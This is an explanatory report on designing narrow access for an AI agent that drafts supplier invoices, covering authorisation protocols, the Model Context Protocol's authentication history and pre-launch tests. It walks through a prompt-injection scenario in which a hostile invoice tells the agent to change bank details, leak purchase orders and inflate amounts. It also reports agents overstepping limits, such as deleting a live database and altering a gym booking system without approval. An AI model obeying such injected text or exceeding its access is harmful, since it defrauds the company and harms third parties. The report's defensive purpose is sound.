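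Zhu and Wang propose to authorise the effect and to put the final check next to where the application saves it. The operator first lists every route to each protected effect, then verifies that they all pass through the check. Each route has its own translator, which turns a request into a standard description with ten fields, including who is acting, what they want to do, which resource it affects, who receives the result, and for what purpose. A button and a spreadsheet that would make the same change should produce the same description, so the same policy can apply to both.

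The protocol then has two steps:

1. **Prepare.** The system translates the request and compares the effect with what the user has authorised. It also considers earlier effects, so that an agent allowed to read a confidential document and to send email can't automatically email that document to an outsider. It reads the current state of whatever the agent wants to change and issues a single-use ticket for this effect by this route.
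2. **Commit.** Just before saving the change, the system translates the request again and checks it against the ticket. It refuses if the effect, the route, the permission or the current state has changed. Otherwise it saves the change, uses up the ticket and produces a receipt.

The ticket is valid for only one route because two routes to the same effect may differ in their details. For example, the spreadsheet upload might clear every field the agent left blank. If an agent prepares a change on the supplier's page and then tries to make it by upload, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to prepare the change again. Checking the current state catches any edits a colleague makes to the supplier's record after the agent prepares its change but before the application saves it.

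If no receipt arrives, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate. The change may already have happened, so the agent has to check before trying again. If it assumed the change had failed, it could make the same payment twice.

The reference version covers 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access. Each can be reached through any of five interfaces, making 60 routes: the screen, the command line, a programming interface, scripts, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios in each of two versions of the software, for 3,464 runs. The system committed the effect in 960 runs, denied it in 2,312, and committed it after a second preparation in 192. Every run produced the result they had specified.

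They also calculated what would happen with some protections missing. A guard on only one interface gave the right answer in 33.3% of the scenarios. A shared policy for all interfaces, without the tickets or the checks on current state and earlier effects, gave it in 83.1%. These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included, so they don't predict how often a real agent would get past a guard.

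The perfect score likewise shows that the software follows its specification in a simulated setting. The tests used no live agent or commercial application, and the researchers have kept the code and test records private. The guarantees cover only registered routes, so if the operator forgets to register the spreadsheet upload, the protocol doesn't protect it. Zhu and Wang also point out that the reference version doesn't track data moving through screenshots or the clipboard, which a computer-using agent may use constantly.

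The clerk's company couldn't add this protocol to the accounting application by itself, because the final check has to run where the vendor's software saves the data. The application's own permission check is the closest existing equivalent, and it should apply whether a change comes from the supplier's page or from a spreadsheet. But that check uses the permissions of the account's role, so it stops the agent from changing bank details only if the role lacks permission to change them.

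## Why settle access before building the agent?

The clerk's company could arrange a narrow role for the agent before building the agent, while building it, or after it has proved useful. The usual advice is to arrange the role first, but that can mean two things.

The strong claim is that the access model must be complete before anyone writes code. The clerk's company would then have to decide every permission before seeing the agent read a single invoice. The moderate claim is that the company must settle the access model before the agent touches a live account, where the data is real and mistakes have real effects. This would let a developer start immediately with invented invoices and a test copy of the application.

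ebarroca, in *No Secrets for Agents*, comes close to the strong claim. The post promotes Vertesia, a company that sells a platform for running agents. ebarroca accepts that people can build an agent on a laptop without thinking about identity, but argues that they can't take it to real customers and patch identity in afterwards. "The auth layer has to be designed from the start", because every other part will depend on it. Yet Vertesia's own layer is unfinished. ebarroca writes that the platform should check, before each tool call, whether the user or agent may take that action, and admits that it doesn't yet do so for every call. Apparently even a firm believer in designing access first has to build some of it later.

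The argument for settling access early has five premises:

1. Access decides architecture: where the agent runs, which interface it uses, which account it works in and what it records.
2. A borrowed session makes the prototype work, and so removes the reason to replace it.
3. An agent that succeeds with broad access may fail once the company cuts that access.
4. Accounts and roles depend on other people, who need time.
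5. People can review rules that somebody wrote in advance.

### Which access decisions are expensive to change?

NIST makes the general point that the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how a company can identify and authorise it. Running agents on employees' own computers, for example, makes it hard to keep one central register of agents and encourages people to leave fixed credentials in local files.

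But some access decisions are much easier to change than others. For the clerk's agent, they might compare like this:

| Decision | What a later change would involve |
|---|---|
| Which account the agent uses | The administrator creates an account, and the credential broker fills in a different login |
| Where the browser runs | Someone sets up another machine and logs in again, and the vendor may have to agree |
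| Screen or programming interface | The developer rewrites most of the agent |
| Whether the log names the clerk who started each run | The developer makes a small change, but nobody can reliably add the names to old entries |

The application has only web pages, so the clerk's company has no choice of interface. Most of the other changes are manageable for one agent with two logins.

The case for settling access first is much stronger for an agent that serves many people. ebarroca describes one that prepares a morning briefing for a salesperson from customer records, emails, support tickets and a calendar. Each source has its own rules about who may see what, so a single run may involve several permissions. If the developer built that agent around one key with access to everything, every connection would need changing later.

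### Why a working prototype keeps its first login

According to NIST, giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a proof of concept running. Letting the agent use the clerk's open browser is even faster. ebarroca thinks many demonstrations look impressive because they run as one developer with access to everything, so nobody has to ask whose permissions should apply. Once the agent works, replacing its login takes effort and adds nothing users would notice.

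A commenter from Atsign, which develops identity software for agents, wrote under NIST's post that each of these shortcuts was the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon". The commenter doubted that guidance would change this and wanted to make the safe method the easiest.

This is a plausible account of how people behave, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The PocketOS deletion shows the danger of leftover access, but not how often prototypes keep their original access. To find out, someone would have to follow a group of prototypes into regular use and count how many still used the login they started with.

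### What a trial with broad access measures

Suppose the agent enters all 20 of a day's invoices correctly during a trial in the clerk's browser. Four of the invoices lack an order number, which the agent finds by searching the rest of the mailbox. With access to only the invoice folder, it would have finished 16. The trial result therefore depends on the clerk's permissions, most of which the company plans to take away from the agent.

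CSAgent's rules also stopped agents from finishing some tasks, and Noyan's limits sometimes removed a permission that a task needed. How much the success rate drops depends heavily on the task and on how strict the rules are, so a company can't subtract a standard amount from its own trial result.

It can, however, repeat the trial with the narrower access after coding has started, as long as it does so before anyone relies on the success rate.

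### Waiting for accounts and roles

An administrator might create an account for the clerk's agent in a few minutes, but the vendor might take weeks to answer a question about automated use. The developer controls neither, so it makes sense to ask early, even before knowing every permission the agent will need.

A developer normally has to register an app with a service before the app can request access. That is impractical when many AI applications need to connect to many servers. To remove this kind of wait, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself.

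In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 2,428 servers that used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. But South calls open registration a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Manual registration is slow partly because someone finds out who is asking for access.

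### What a review can catch

If a company writes its rules down, the clerk, the administrator and someone from security can all read them before the agent starts, which they can't do if a model generates the rules during each task. In CSAgent's tests, rules generated that way differed even when the function was the same.

Reviews of software give a rough idea of how much this might help. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. Reviews in which each reader takes an assigned perspective catch 35% more defects than undirected reviews. For instance, the clerk might notice that the agent can't open credit notes, while the administrator might notice that its role includes exporting the supplier list.

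These figures are for software defects. Lists of permissions are shorter and perhaps easier to check, but a review that misses 40% of the problems still isn't enough by itself. Boehm and Basili add that reviews and testing catch different kinds of defect, which is a reason to run the agent before finalizing the rules.

### How the Model Context Protocol added authentication

MCP is a useful example of leaving access until later, because its designers published the protocol without authentication and have been adding it ever since. MCP connects agents to tools through commands rather than screens, but the comparison here is about when access was designed.

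Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left out authentication and authorisation and allowed each client and server to arrange their own. That was less of a problem for a server on the user's own computer than for one that anybody on the internet could reach. Later versions filled the gap in steps:

| Version | Main changes to access |
|---|---|
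| November 2024 | None required |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | The MCP server checks tokens, and clients find out which authorisation server issues them |
| November 2025 | A server can ask for further scopes when a task needs them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who sent an authorisation response and keep each credential with the server that issued it |

The diagrams in the March version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) showed the MCP server handling authorisation itself. Eight days after that version's date, Parecki (2025) pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that this wasn't necessary. den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* explains that developers had to implement OAuth procedures from scratch, although most of them weren't security experts. Identity specialists helped to redesign the specification so that developers could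 use an established login provider instead.

The June version, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopted that separation. It also required clients to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain a token meant for another.

More than a year later, the designers were still closing gaps. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes six further proposals on authorisation. One addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses one authorisation server with another. MCP is particularly exposed to these because one client often deals with many servers. The final version, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires clients to check the issuer's name when a response includes it, but only recommends that servers include the name, so the protection is incomplete.

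The July release also made changes that broke existing software, mostly to remove the protocol's sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Developers had ten weeks to test them. The designers also removed a command for listing long-running tasks because they couldn't limit it safely without sessions. That removal shows how architecture and access depend on each other, though adding authentication late doesn't account for the whole redesign.

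The cost in working hours is unknown. What the retrofit left undone is clearer, because researchers have scanned the servers. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers and sorted them by how they authenticate callers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer and business records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

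Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample probably makes MCP look worse than it is, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls.

Other scans differ on how many servers have moved on from the original version. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the November 2024 version. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 reachable services in April, 89.4% of them on the March 2025 version. The scanning programs may account for some of the difference, since a server normally uses the version a caller proposes if it supports it. Neither figure shows how many servers require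 a login, because the protocol makes logins optional.

MCP's authorisation also covers only the connection between the client and the MCP server. South notes that developers often use custom arrangements if the server then has to log in to a customer database. Wiz found servers that accepted anonymous callers and used a stored credential to fetch data for them. One returned a named person's retirement account balance.

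So it was possible to add authentication later, but the new specification did not fix existing servers. It is unclear whether an earlier design would have gone better. The first attempt, in March 2025, had mistakes that people noticed when they tried to use it, and an attempt in November 2024 might have had the same ones.

### How bank-data services moved away from passwords

Banking has an older version of this problem. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as them, and copy balances and transactions from the bank's web pages. This practice, called screen scraping, gave the apps more authority than they needed, much as a borrowed session does for a computer-using agent.

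In 2015, the European Union adopted its second Payment Services Directive, which requires banks to give licensed companies access to a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees. The detailed technical rules took effect in September 2019, almost four years later. Many banks complied by building dedicated programming interfaces, so banks bore much of the expense of replacing the apps' shortcut.

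The directive covers payment accounts, which leaves out most mortgages and investments. It also doesn't apply in the United States, where Axios reported this autumn that customers were handing full bank logins to AI agents. So a better method can exist for years without ending password sharing.

This precedent supports the premise that a working login is hard to replace, since it took a law to do it in Europe. But designing access first has a limit. An early budgeting app could not have used a narrow bank interface because none existed, and its makers would have had to wait years for one. The clerk's company is in a similar position if the accounting vendor offers no suitable role. It can refuse to proceed or accept a broader role with other safeguards, but it can't design the vendor's permissions.

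### Do late fixes cost more?

A more general argument for designing access early is that software mistakes cost more to fix the later someone finds them. The first item in Boehm and Basili's list is that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a range of 50 to 200 times, from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Papaccio.

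Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation they found for these claims to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. The book's famous chart combines data on large systems from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the engineering company TRW. For the larger projects, it shows costs rising about 100-fold even before delivery. The sources didn't publish the individual data points, and in two of them it isn't clear whether "cost" means working time or money.

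Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with 47,376 logged defects. The teams recorded when each mistake entered the project, when they removed it and how long their work took. The median times in minutes barely resemble the old chart:

| Where the mistake arose | Early fix | Late fix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8, in requirements review | 24, in unit testing | 3.0 times |
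| Requirements | 13, in requirements review | 24, in system testing | 1.8 times |
| Design | 11, in design review | 13, in system testing | 1.2 times |
| Coding | 10, in code review | 13, in system testing | 1.3 times |

Only the increase for planning mistakes was statistically significant. The effect wasn't large for the slowest fixes either, since the biggest increase at the 90th percentile was also threefold.

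This is good evidence against a universal law, but the projects weren't typical of all software. They all used the Team Software Process, which emphasises careful planning and early reviews. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. The data also stop before delivery, so they don't directly test Boehm and Basili's figure for problems found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in complex systems, where early decisions about basic architecture may be too expensive to change.

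Other evidence falls between these results. Boehm and Basili also give a ratio of about 5:1 for small, noncritical systems, and report that good architecture can lower the ratio even in large ones. Menzies and colleagues mention a million-line missile defence system where design changes took about twice the effort of changes during coding and testing. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* adds that finding a mistake early has its own cost, which people tend to overlook when they claim savings.

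For a small agent like the clerk's, the general rule therefore gives little support to the strong claim. An administrator might take ten minutes to change the agent's role, whether in the first week or the tenth.

But if the agent changes a supplier's bank details before its role is corrected, and the company pays a fraudster as a result, a ten-minute correction won't recover the money. None of these studies of fixing time includes that sort of loss. It can occur only once the agent has access to something real, so it is more sensible to set the deadline for settling access at the point when the agent gets a live account than at the point when coding starts.

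We know of no study that directly compares early and late access design for agents. A fair test would give similar teams the same task, have some settle access first and others add it later, and compare working hours, success rates and harmful actions. Without such a test, the case for early design depends on these parallels and on the incidents, and we can't say how much time it would save or how much damage it would prevent.

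### The case for building first

The best reason to build a prototype early is that nobody knows exactly what the agent needs until it runs. The clerk's list of five effects looks complete, but it would have a gap if some suppliers sent a link to an online portal instead of an attachment. Boehm and Basili observe that interactive systems often turn out better when their requirements emerge from prototypes, and they warn against treating every such change as an avoidable defect. A company that insisted on finishing the access model first would probably guess at the gaps and, out of caution, request more access than the agent needs.

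An agent's flexibility makes this harder. South says that authorising flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege. If the company permits every path the agent might take, the agent has more authority than it needs, but if it permits only the expected path, the agent fails whenever something unusual happens. The conflict is mild for invoices, because the clerk can handle the odd ones. It is much more serious for a general assistant, which people use because they can't predict their next request.

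Changing standards are another reason not to settle everything at once. MCP had five versions in less than 21 months. A developer who built an authorisation server to follow the March 2025 version would have found a simpler arrangement in the specification by June. MCP's designers now promise at least 12 months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it, which should make such surprises less common.

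Settling access first also delays the agent, so the clerk keeps typing in invoices while the company perfects its permissions. NIST criticises companies for putting features before security, but finds their wish for a return on their AI investment understandable. Menzies and colleagues conclude that new processes for removing problems sooner have no guaranteed return.

Some figures from Boehm and Basili suggest when extra care pays off. In their data from 161 projects, highly dependable software cost about 50% more per instruction to develop. It then cost 15% less to maintain than to develop, whereas undependable software cost 50% more. They assume that development accounts for 30% of the work and maintenance for 70%. If developing an undependable instruction costs 1, the totals are:

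- Undependable: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- Dependable: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (1.5 × 0.85) ≈ 1.34

The two are nearly equal before counting the damage from failures. A throwaway script isn't used long enough to justify the extra work, while an agent that handles payments for years probably is. The comparison is rough, since dependability covers much more than access, but it suggests that the effort should depend on the stakes.

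### Settling access in stages

These objections defeat the strong claim, at least as a general rule. They do much less damage to the moderate one, because a company can learn what an agent needs without giving it a live account:

1. **Before coding**, the company decides what the agent must never do, asks the vendor about automated use and roles, and settles anything that would be expensive to change.
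2. **In a test environment**, the agent works on invented invoices and suppliers. The developer records which pages it opens and which changes it makes.
3. **Before going live**, the company turns the record into a narrow list of permissions, has people review it, and repeats the tests with only those permissions.
4. **In the live account**, the agent starts with that list. The company adds a permission only when someone requests it and another person agrees.

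The agent must not be able to reach live systems from the test environment. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a token that could delete the live database. So the clerk's agent should be tested with a test mailbox and a browser that isn't logged in to any real accounts, on a machine that holds no credentials for the live systems.

The record needs interpretation too, because it shows what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the agent searched the whole mailbox for an order number, the developer has to decide whether that was necessary or just convenient. The record may also be incomplete, since a few weeks of test invoices may not include foreign currencies or refunds. The clerk can add some of these cases from experience, and the others will turn up later as requests for wider access.

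Programming interfaces already have a way to widen access gradually. In the November 2025 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server can respond to a request by naming the extra scope it requires, and the client can then ask for consent to that scope. An agent can therefore start with very little access. But over many requests it could accumulate access almost as broad as a person's, so the company should periodically remove permissions the agent no longer uses.

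The accounting application's web pages offer nothing comparable. When the agent lacks a permission there, it must leave the invoice unfinished, and the clerk must ask the administrator to change the role. This is slower, but it avoids deciding on access in the middle of a task, when people tend to approve whatever lets the work continue.

Staging works best when the tasks repeat. It doesn't resolve the conflict between flexibility and least privilege for a general assistant, whose next task may be very different from its last. The company doesn't have to guess which standard will become dominant, because a rule such as "The agent may create drafts but not submit them" limits what the agent may do and remains valid whether a token, a role or something newer enforces it.

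However, an attacker could be behind a request for wider access. If an invoice contained an instruction to update the supplier's bank details before saving a draft, the agent might report that it was missing a permission. Before deciding whether the job has really changed, the administrator should look at the invoices the agent couldn't finish rather than rely on its explanation.

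## What does an access design look like for one agent?

A company that settles access in stages needs a specific design to review and test. For the clerk's invoice agent, one page is enough. The decisions are easiest to make in this order, because earlier ones constrain later ones: effects, interface, principal, role, credential, machine, limits, log and shutdown. For example, the choice of role depends on which effects it has to cover. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

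The company should also ask whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in four other countries co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. If most of the invoices came from suppliers who could send them in a format the application imports, the clerk might not need an agent. Paying invoices isn't low-risk, though drafting them for a person to check arguably is.

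### Effects, interface, account and role

The task needs five effects, two in the mailbox and three in the accounting application, as long as the agent leaves unusual invoices to the clerk.

The company can choose a different interface for each service. The mail service has a programming interface, so a small program can fetch the messages and pass the attachments to the model. The agent's browser then doesn't need to be logged in to the mail service, so the agent has no "Send" button to click. The accounting application has only web pages, so the agent has to use the screen there.

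Access through a programming interface isn't always narrower than access through a screen. Scalekit's *Xero* describes a connector that lets an agent draft, authorise, update and void invoices in Xero, an accounting service. Xero is replacing its broad scopes with narrower ones, but apps created before March 2, 2026 have until September 2027 to switch, according to its *Granular Scopes*.

For mail, Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator can let a program read mail but not send it, and only in chosen mailboxes. The limit applies to whole mailboxes rather than folders, so the company could create a separate mailbox and have a rule copy the invoice folder's messages into it. The administrator also has to remove any older permission that covers the whole organisation, because permissions in Exchange Online add up and the program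 could otherwise still read everyone's mail.

The agent gets its own account, called "Invoice agent", in the accounting application and a separate identity for the mail program. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether information about an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed account is more practical here, because otherwise an administrator would have to create a new user for each run. Each run gets its own number, so that anyone reading the log can tell Monday's work from Tuesday's.

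The role is the hardest choice because it depends on what the vendor offers. In *Permissions*, Xero tells a customer about a draft-only role whose users see only the drafts and related transactions they created. That role would prevent the agent from approving anything, but it would also hide other people's purchase orders, which the agent needs. Xero's purchases role includes purchase orders, but it also lets the user approve bills. In Xero's *User role- Limit invoice only draft only users to their own invoices*, a company owner complains that an employee with that access could see every bill in the business, including those from colleagues working as subcontractors.

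Other products divide permissions differently. Intuit lets QuickBooks customers create custom roles, but doesn't offer separate view, create, edit and delete permissions for all of them. Sage Intacct's *Accounts Payable permissions* describes separate permissions for approving invoices and approving suppliers, with several approval levels based on the amount.

The clerk's application has no draft-only role, and the narrowest role that covers the task permits seven effects. If the application had a draft-only role, the company could change the task to fit it by having the clerk export the open purchase orders each morning and give the agent the list. The agent then wouldn't need to see them in the application. This would add a daily chore, and the list would soon be out of date, but it might be worthwhile for large payments.

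### Credential, machine and limits

A credential broker fills in the accounting password, and the clerk approves the login at the start of each run. The agent's program logs out at the end, because the session would otherwise outlast the approval. The program gets a new mail token for each run. Culea proposes access tokens that last about 15 minutes for agents on a user's own machine. Culea would not give these agents refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without another login, because a thief could use a refresh token for much longer. Fifteen minutes is plenty for the invoice program because it downloads the day's messages at the start.

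The agent runs on a company computer used for nothing else, as Microsoft recommends for its own computer-use tool. The browser may open only the accounting application and its login page. Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio says that the tool's list of allowed sites stops the agent from acting on other sites, but not from opening them. Just opening a page can expose the model to hostile text, so the company should also restrict the browser itself, which Microsoft suggests doing through the browser's policy settings.

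On approvals, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action, and never leave that decision to the agent. Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin offer a simple way to decide, based on how serious an effect is and whether it can be undone:

| Kind of effect | Default control in the slides | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
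| Observing | Automatic, with narrow credentials | Viewing a purchase order |
| Shared but reversible change | Notify people | Saving a draft |
| Consequential effect outside the system | A person approves the exact action | Approving an invoice |
| Irreversible or destructive effect | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Paying a new supplier |

So the agent can save drafts without asking, and the clerk receives a summary. The agent's instructions should end with saving the draft. Microsoft's sample instructions for an invoice agent end with "Submit the invoice form, no confirmation needed". That line is harmless on the demonstration site it was written for, but it would be a bad one to copy.

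The program that carries out the clicks can enforce some limits without relying on the model. It gives the model one invoice at a time, each in a new conversation, so text in one invoice can't influence how the model reads the next. It moves to the next invoice as soon as the application confirms a saved draft, and ends the run after 30 invoices or 15 minutes.

### Log and shutdown

The agent's program keeps its own log of who started each run and which email the figures came from. It puts the run number in the draft's notes field so that an administrator can match this log to the application's. Microsoft recommends making each important action traceable from the user's request, through the policy check, to the result, and warns against putting passwords or tokens in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents should have no write access to their logs, so the program sends its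 entries to a different machine.

To stop the agent in an emergency, the clerk should first stop the program, then have the administrator disable the accounting account and end its sessions. Removing the mail permission comes last because it may take effect slowly. Microsoft says such a change takes 30 minutes to two hours in Exchange Online, and that programs in active use can keep their old access the longest.

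The design also needs an end date for the agent's account, so that the account closes unless somebody reviews the agent's permissions and renews it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent, and an attacker who gets into a minor tool gains all of its permissions.

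### The four effects left over

Read-only access to the invoice folder permits two effects, the accounting role seven and the bank none. The agent can therefore cause nine effects, of which it needs five. That leaves a surplus of four, down from 35 in the borrowed session. All four are in the accounting application:

| Surplus effect | What could go wrong | What contains it |
|---|---|---|
| View other invoices | Private prices reach the model and the screenshots | The agent can't send mail or open other sites, and the company deletes screenshots after 30 days |
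| Edit existing drafts | The agent changes a colleague's figures | The application keeps earlier versions, and the clerk compares each draft with its invoice |
| Approve an invoice | A false invoice joins the payment list | A person makes every payment and checks who approved the invoice |
| Create a supplier | An attacker's bank details enter the supplier list | A second person phones each new supplier before the first payment, using a number from somewhere other than the invoice |

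Being able to both create suppliers and approve invoices is riskier than having either ability alone. The agent could create a false supplier, enter an invoice from it and approve that invoice. Nothing in the clerk's application would prevent this, so the safeguard is the person at the bank portal. In a product like Sage Intacct, an administrator could instead withhold the permissions for approving suppliers and invoices.

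The agent never needs to create suppliers or approve invoices, so any case of it doing either is a fault. A daily report of suppliers created and invoices approved by "Invoice agent" should be empty, so it is quick to read. Checking this report is more dependable than expecting the agent to ask for help. Microsoft warned in an older version of its guidance that its automatic review prompts might not detect certain actions.

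### The specification

Another company could keep the left column and replace the right:

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Copy supplier invoices from one mail folder into draft invoices |
| **Owner** | The accounts clerk, with the application's administrator as deputy |
| **Needed effects** | Read the invoice folder; download attachments; search suppliers; view purchase orders; create a draft invoice |
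| **Forbidden effects** | Everything else, above all changing bank details, approving invoices, sending mail and making payments |
| **Interfaces** | Mail: programming interface. Accounting: screen |
| **Principals** | "Invoice agent" in accounting; a separate program identity in mail. Only the clerk and the deputy may start a run |
| **Role** | Mail: read-only, invoice folder. Accounting: narrowest purchases role, seven effects. Bank: none |
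| **Known surplus** | View other invoices; edit existing drafts; approve invoices; create suppliers |
| **Credentials** | Mail: new 15-minute token for each run. Accounting: broker fills the password after the clerk approves; program logs out at the end |
| **Machine and sites** | Dedicated company computer with no other credentials; accounting application and its login page only |
| **Approvals** | None for saving a draft. A person approves every invoice and makes every payment |
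| **Limits** | One draft for each invoice; 30 invoices and 15 minutes for each run |
| **Unusual cases** | Leave the invoice, record the reason and notify the clerk |
| **Log** | Run number, who started it, model and instruction versions, source email, actions, result. Keep entries for a year and screenshots for 30 days, on a machine the agent can't write to |
| **Stop** | Stop the program; disable the accounting account and end its sessions; remove the mail permission |
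| **Review and retirement** | Review every three months and after any change to the role. On June 30, 2027, delete both identities, the vault item and any separate mailbox, unless the owner renews them |
| **Vendor's terms** | Written permission for automated use, with the date |

### Two tests before launch

The first test checks that the agent can do the job with only this access. Lightspeed's *OAuth Scopes*, a guide for developers who connect apps to its retail software, strongly recommends testing an app from start to finish with only the permissions it will request. For the clerk's agent, that means running it with exactly the planned role, using a test copy of the accounting application and a test mailbox.

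The company prepares 20 invented invoices, four of them without an order number. The agent passes if it creates 16 correct drafts, leaves the other four undone with a reason, and changes nothing else. An agent that completed all 20 would fail, because it must have guessed the missing numbers or found them somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

The second test checks that forbidden effects fail even when someone tells the agent to attempt them. Of the 40 effects in the borrowed session, 31 should now be impossible. They don't need 31 separate tests, since all ten at the bank fail together if the browser can't open the portal. A tester might give the agent these instructions:

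| Instruction | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Read a message outside the invoice folder | The mail permission |
| Reply to a supplier | The mail permission, which doesn't include sending |
| Change a supplier's bank details on the supplier's page | The accounting role |
| Make the same change by uploading a spreadsheet | The accounting role |
| Open the bank portal | The browser's site list |

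If the model refuses the instruction, that doesn't count as a pass, because it shows only that the model behaved well once and doesn't test the role. A person should then log in to the agent's account and try the same change by hand. For mail, someone should use the program's own token to try to access another mailbox. Exchange Online has a command that reports whether a mailbox is within a program's limits, but it leaves out permissions granted elsewhere in Microsoft's system, so it could miss an old permission that covers every mailbox.

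The tester then checks the application's records, because the agent's report may be wrong. AgentCanary, a testing framework described in TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers*, takes a similar approach. It gives agents working inboxes and virtual financial accounts, and evaluates every action they take as well as their final reply.

If someone tells the agent to use one of the four surplus effects, it will succeed, so the tester checks whether the containment works. The tester has the agent create a supplier and approve an invoice, then confirms that both appear in the daily report and that the person who makes payments would catch them.

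The company should run these tests even if it has read the vendor's documentation. On June 29, 2026, Xero began requiring a special permission to change a supplier's bank details. *Xero*, a help article for the invoice-processing service Datamolino, says that users without the permission can still add bank details while creating a new supplier. Databuzz's *Changes to Xero Accounting API Scopes* says the permission is necessary for any call that creates or updates bank details. Both may be accurate for their own products, but a company that had read only the second could miss a route for fraud. Vendors can also change what a role permits, as Xero did, so the company should repeat both tests whenever that happens and whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

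### One hostile invoice in two designs

Suppose an attacker gets into a supplier's email account and sends an invoice for a real order. The attachment contains hidden instructions for the agent to change the supplier's bank details, email recent purchase orders to an outside address and enter a higher amount. Suppose the model follows them all.

In the borrowed session, the agent changes the bank details, sends the purchase orders from the clerk's mailbox and saves the inflated draft. It could delete the sent message too. If the text also included an instruction to make a payment, the agent could open the bank portal, where only the bank's own checks might stop it. The clerk's name is on every change. The company may not notice until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

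With the access design in place, the agent opens the supplier's record, but the application rejects the new bank details. The agent can't email the purchase orders because it has no mail session, its token doesn't allow sending mail, and the browser can't open another mail site. It still saves the inflated draft. The screenshots show the failed attempt to change the bank details, and the log links that attempt to the email that prompted it.

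The false draft is the most likely remaining harm. The clerk will catch it by comparing the amount with the purchase order. The program could also flag any difference, as long as it reads the order directly from the page instead of using the model's figure. A clerk who typed in every invoice could also be fooled by a false one, but would at least have to look at each amount, whereas someone who checks 20 drafts a day may stop looking closely.

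A better-informed attacker could instead exploit the surplus effects by having the agent create a supplier and approve its invoice. The daily report and the phone call should catch this, but both depend on people doing them every time. The agent could also copy private prices into a draft's notes, where colleagues with narrower access might read them. These harms are smaller and easier to trace than the ones in the borrowed session. If the clerk's company can't accept them, it shouldn't run the agent with this role.

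### A shop with only one kind of login

Now suppose a consumer wants an agent to reorder groceries from a shop. The shop has no programming interface, no roles and no way to invite a second user, so there is one login, and it permits everything. Much of the procedure stops working:

| Step | What is left for the consumer |
|---|---|
| List the effects | Works as before |
| Choose the interface | Only the screen |
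| Choose the principal | Only the consumer, because a new account would lack the order history |
| Pick a role | Impossible |
| Deliver the credential | A broker can hide the password, but the session still permits everything |
| Choose the machine and sites | A separate browser profile, logged in only to the shop |
| Set approvals and limits | Whatever the agent's maker and the card company offer |
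| Define the log | The agent's own history, since the shop records only the consumer |
| Stop and retire | Stop the agent and sign out of all devices; the account itself has to stay open |

The most useful remaining step is to remove the saved payment card from the consumer's account at the shop. The agent can then fill the basket, and the consumer takes back control at checkout to enter the card number. The consumer should also look for gift-card balances, store credit and pay-later options, because the agent could use those to buy things without a card. Removing the card works less well if the shop needs one saved for a subscription.

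A consumer who wants the agent to complete the purchase alone can use a card with a low limit. If the weekly shop costs about $70, a limit of $80 keeps the loss from a mistake small. The card company enforces the limit, so hostile text on the shop's pages can't raise it. But the agent can still spend up to $80 on the wrong groceries, which may be hard to return.

Approval at checkout is better at catching wrong items, as long as the consumer checks the basket, total and delivery address. But it covers only that purchase. The agent could still cancel an earlier order, change the saved address or read years of order history without reaching the checkout.

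In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that shows how little payment controls may help. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant changed an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented either change. The booking system also seems to have failed to enforce its own rules, which a customer can't fix.

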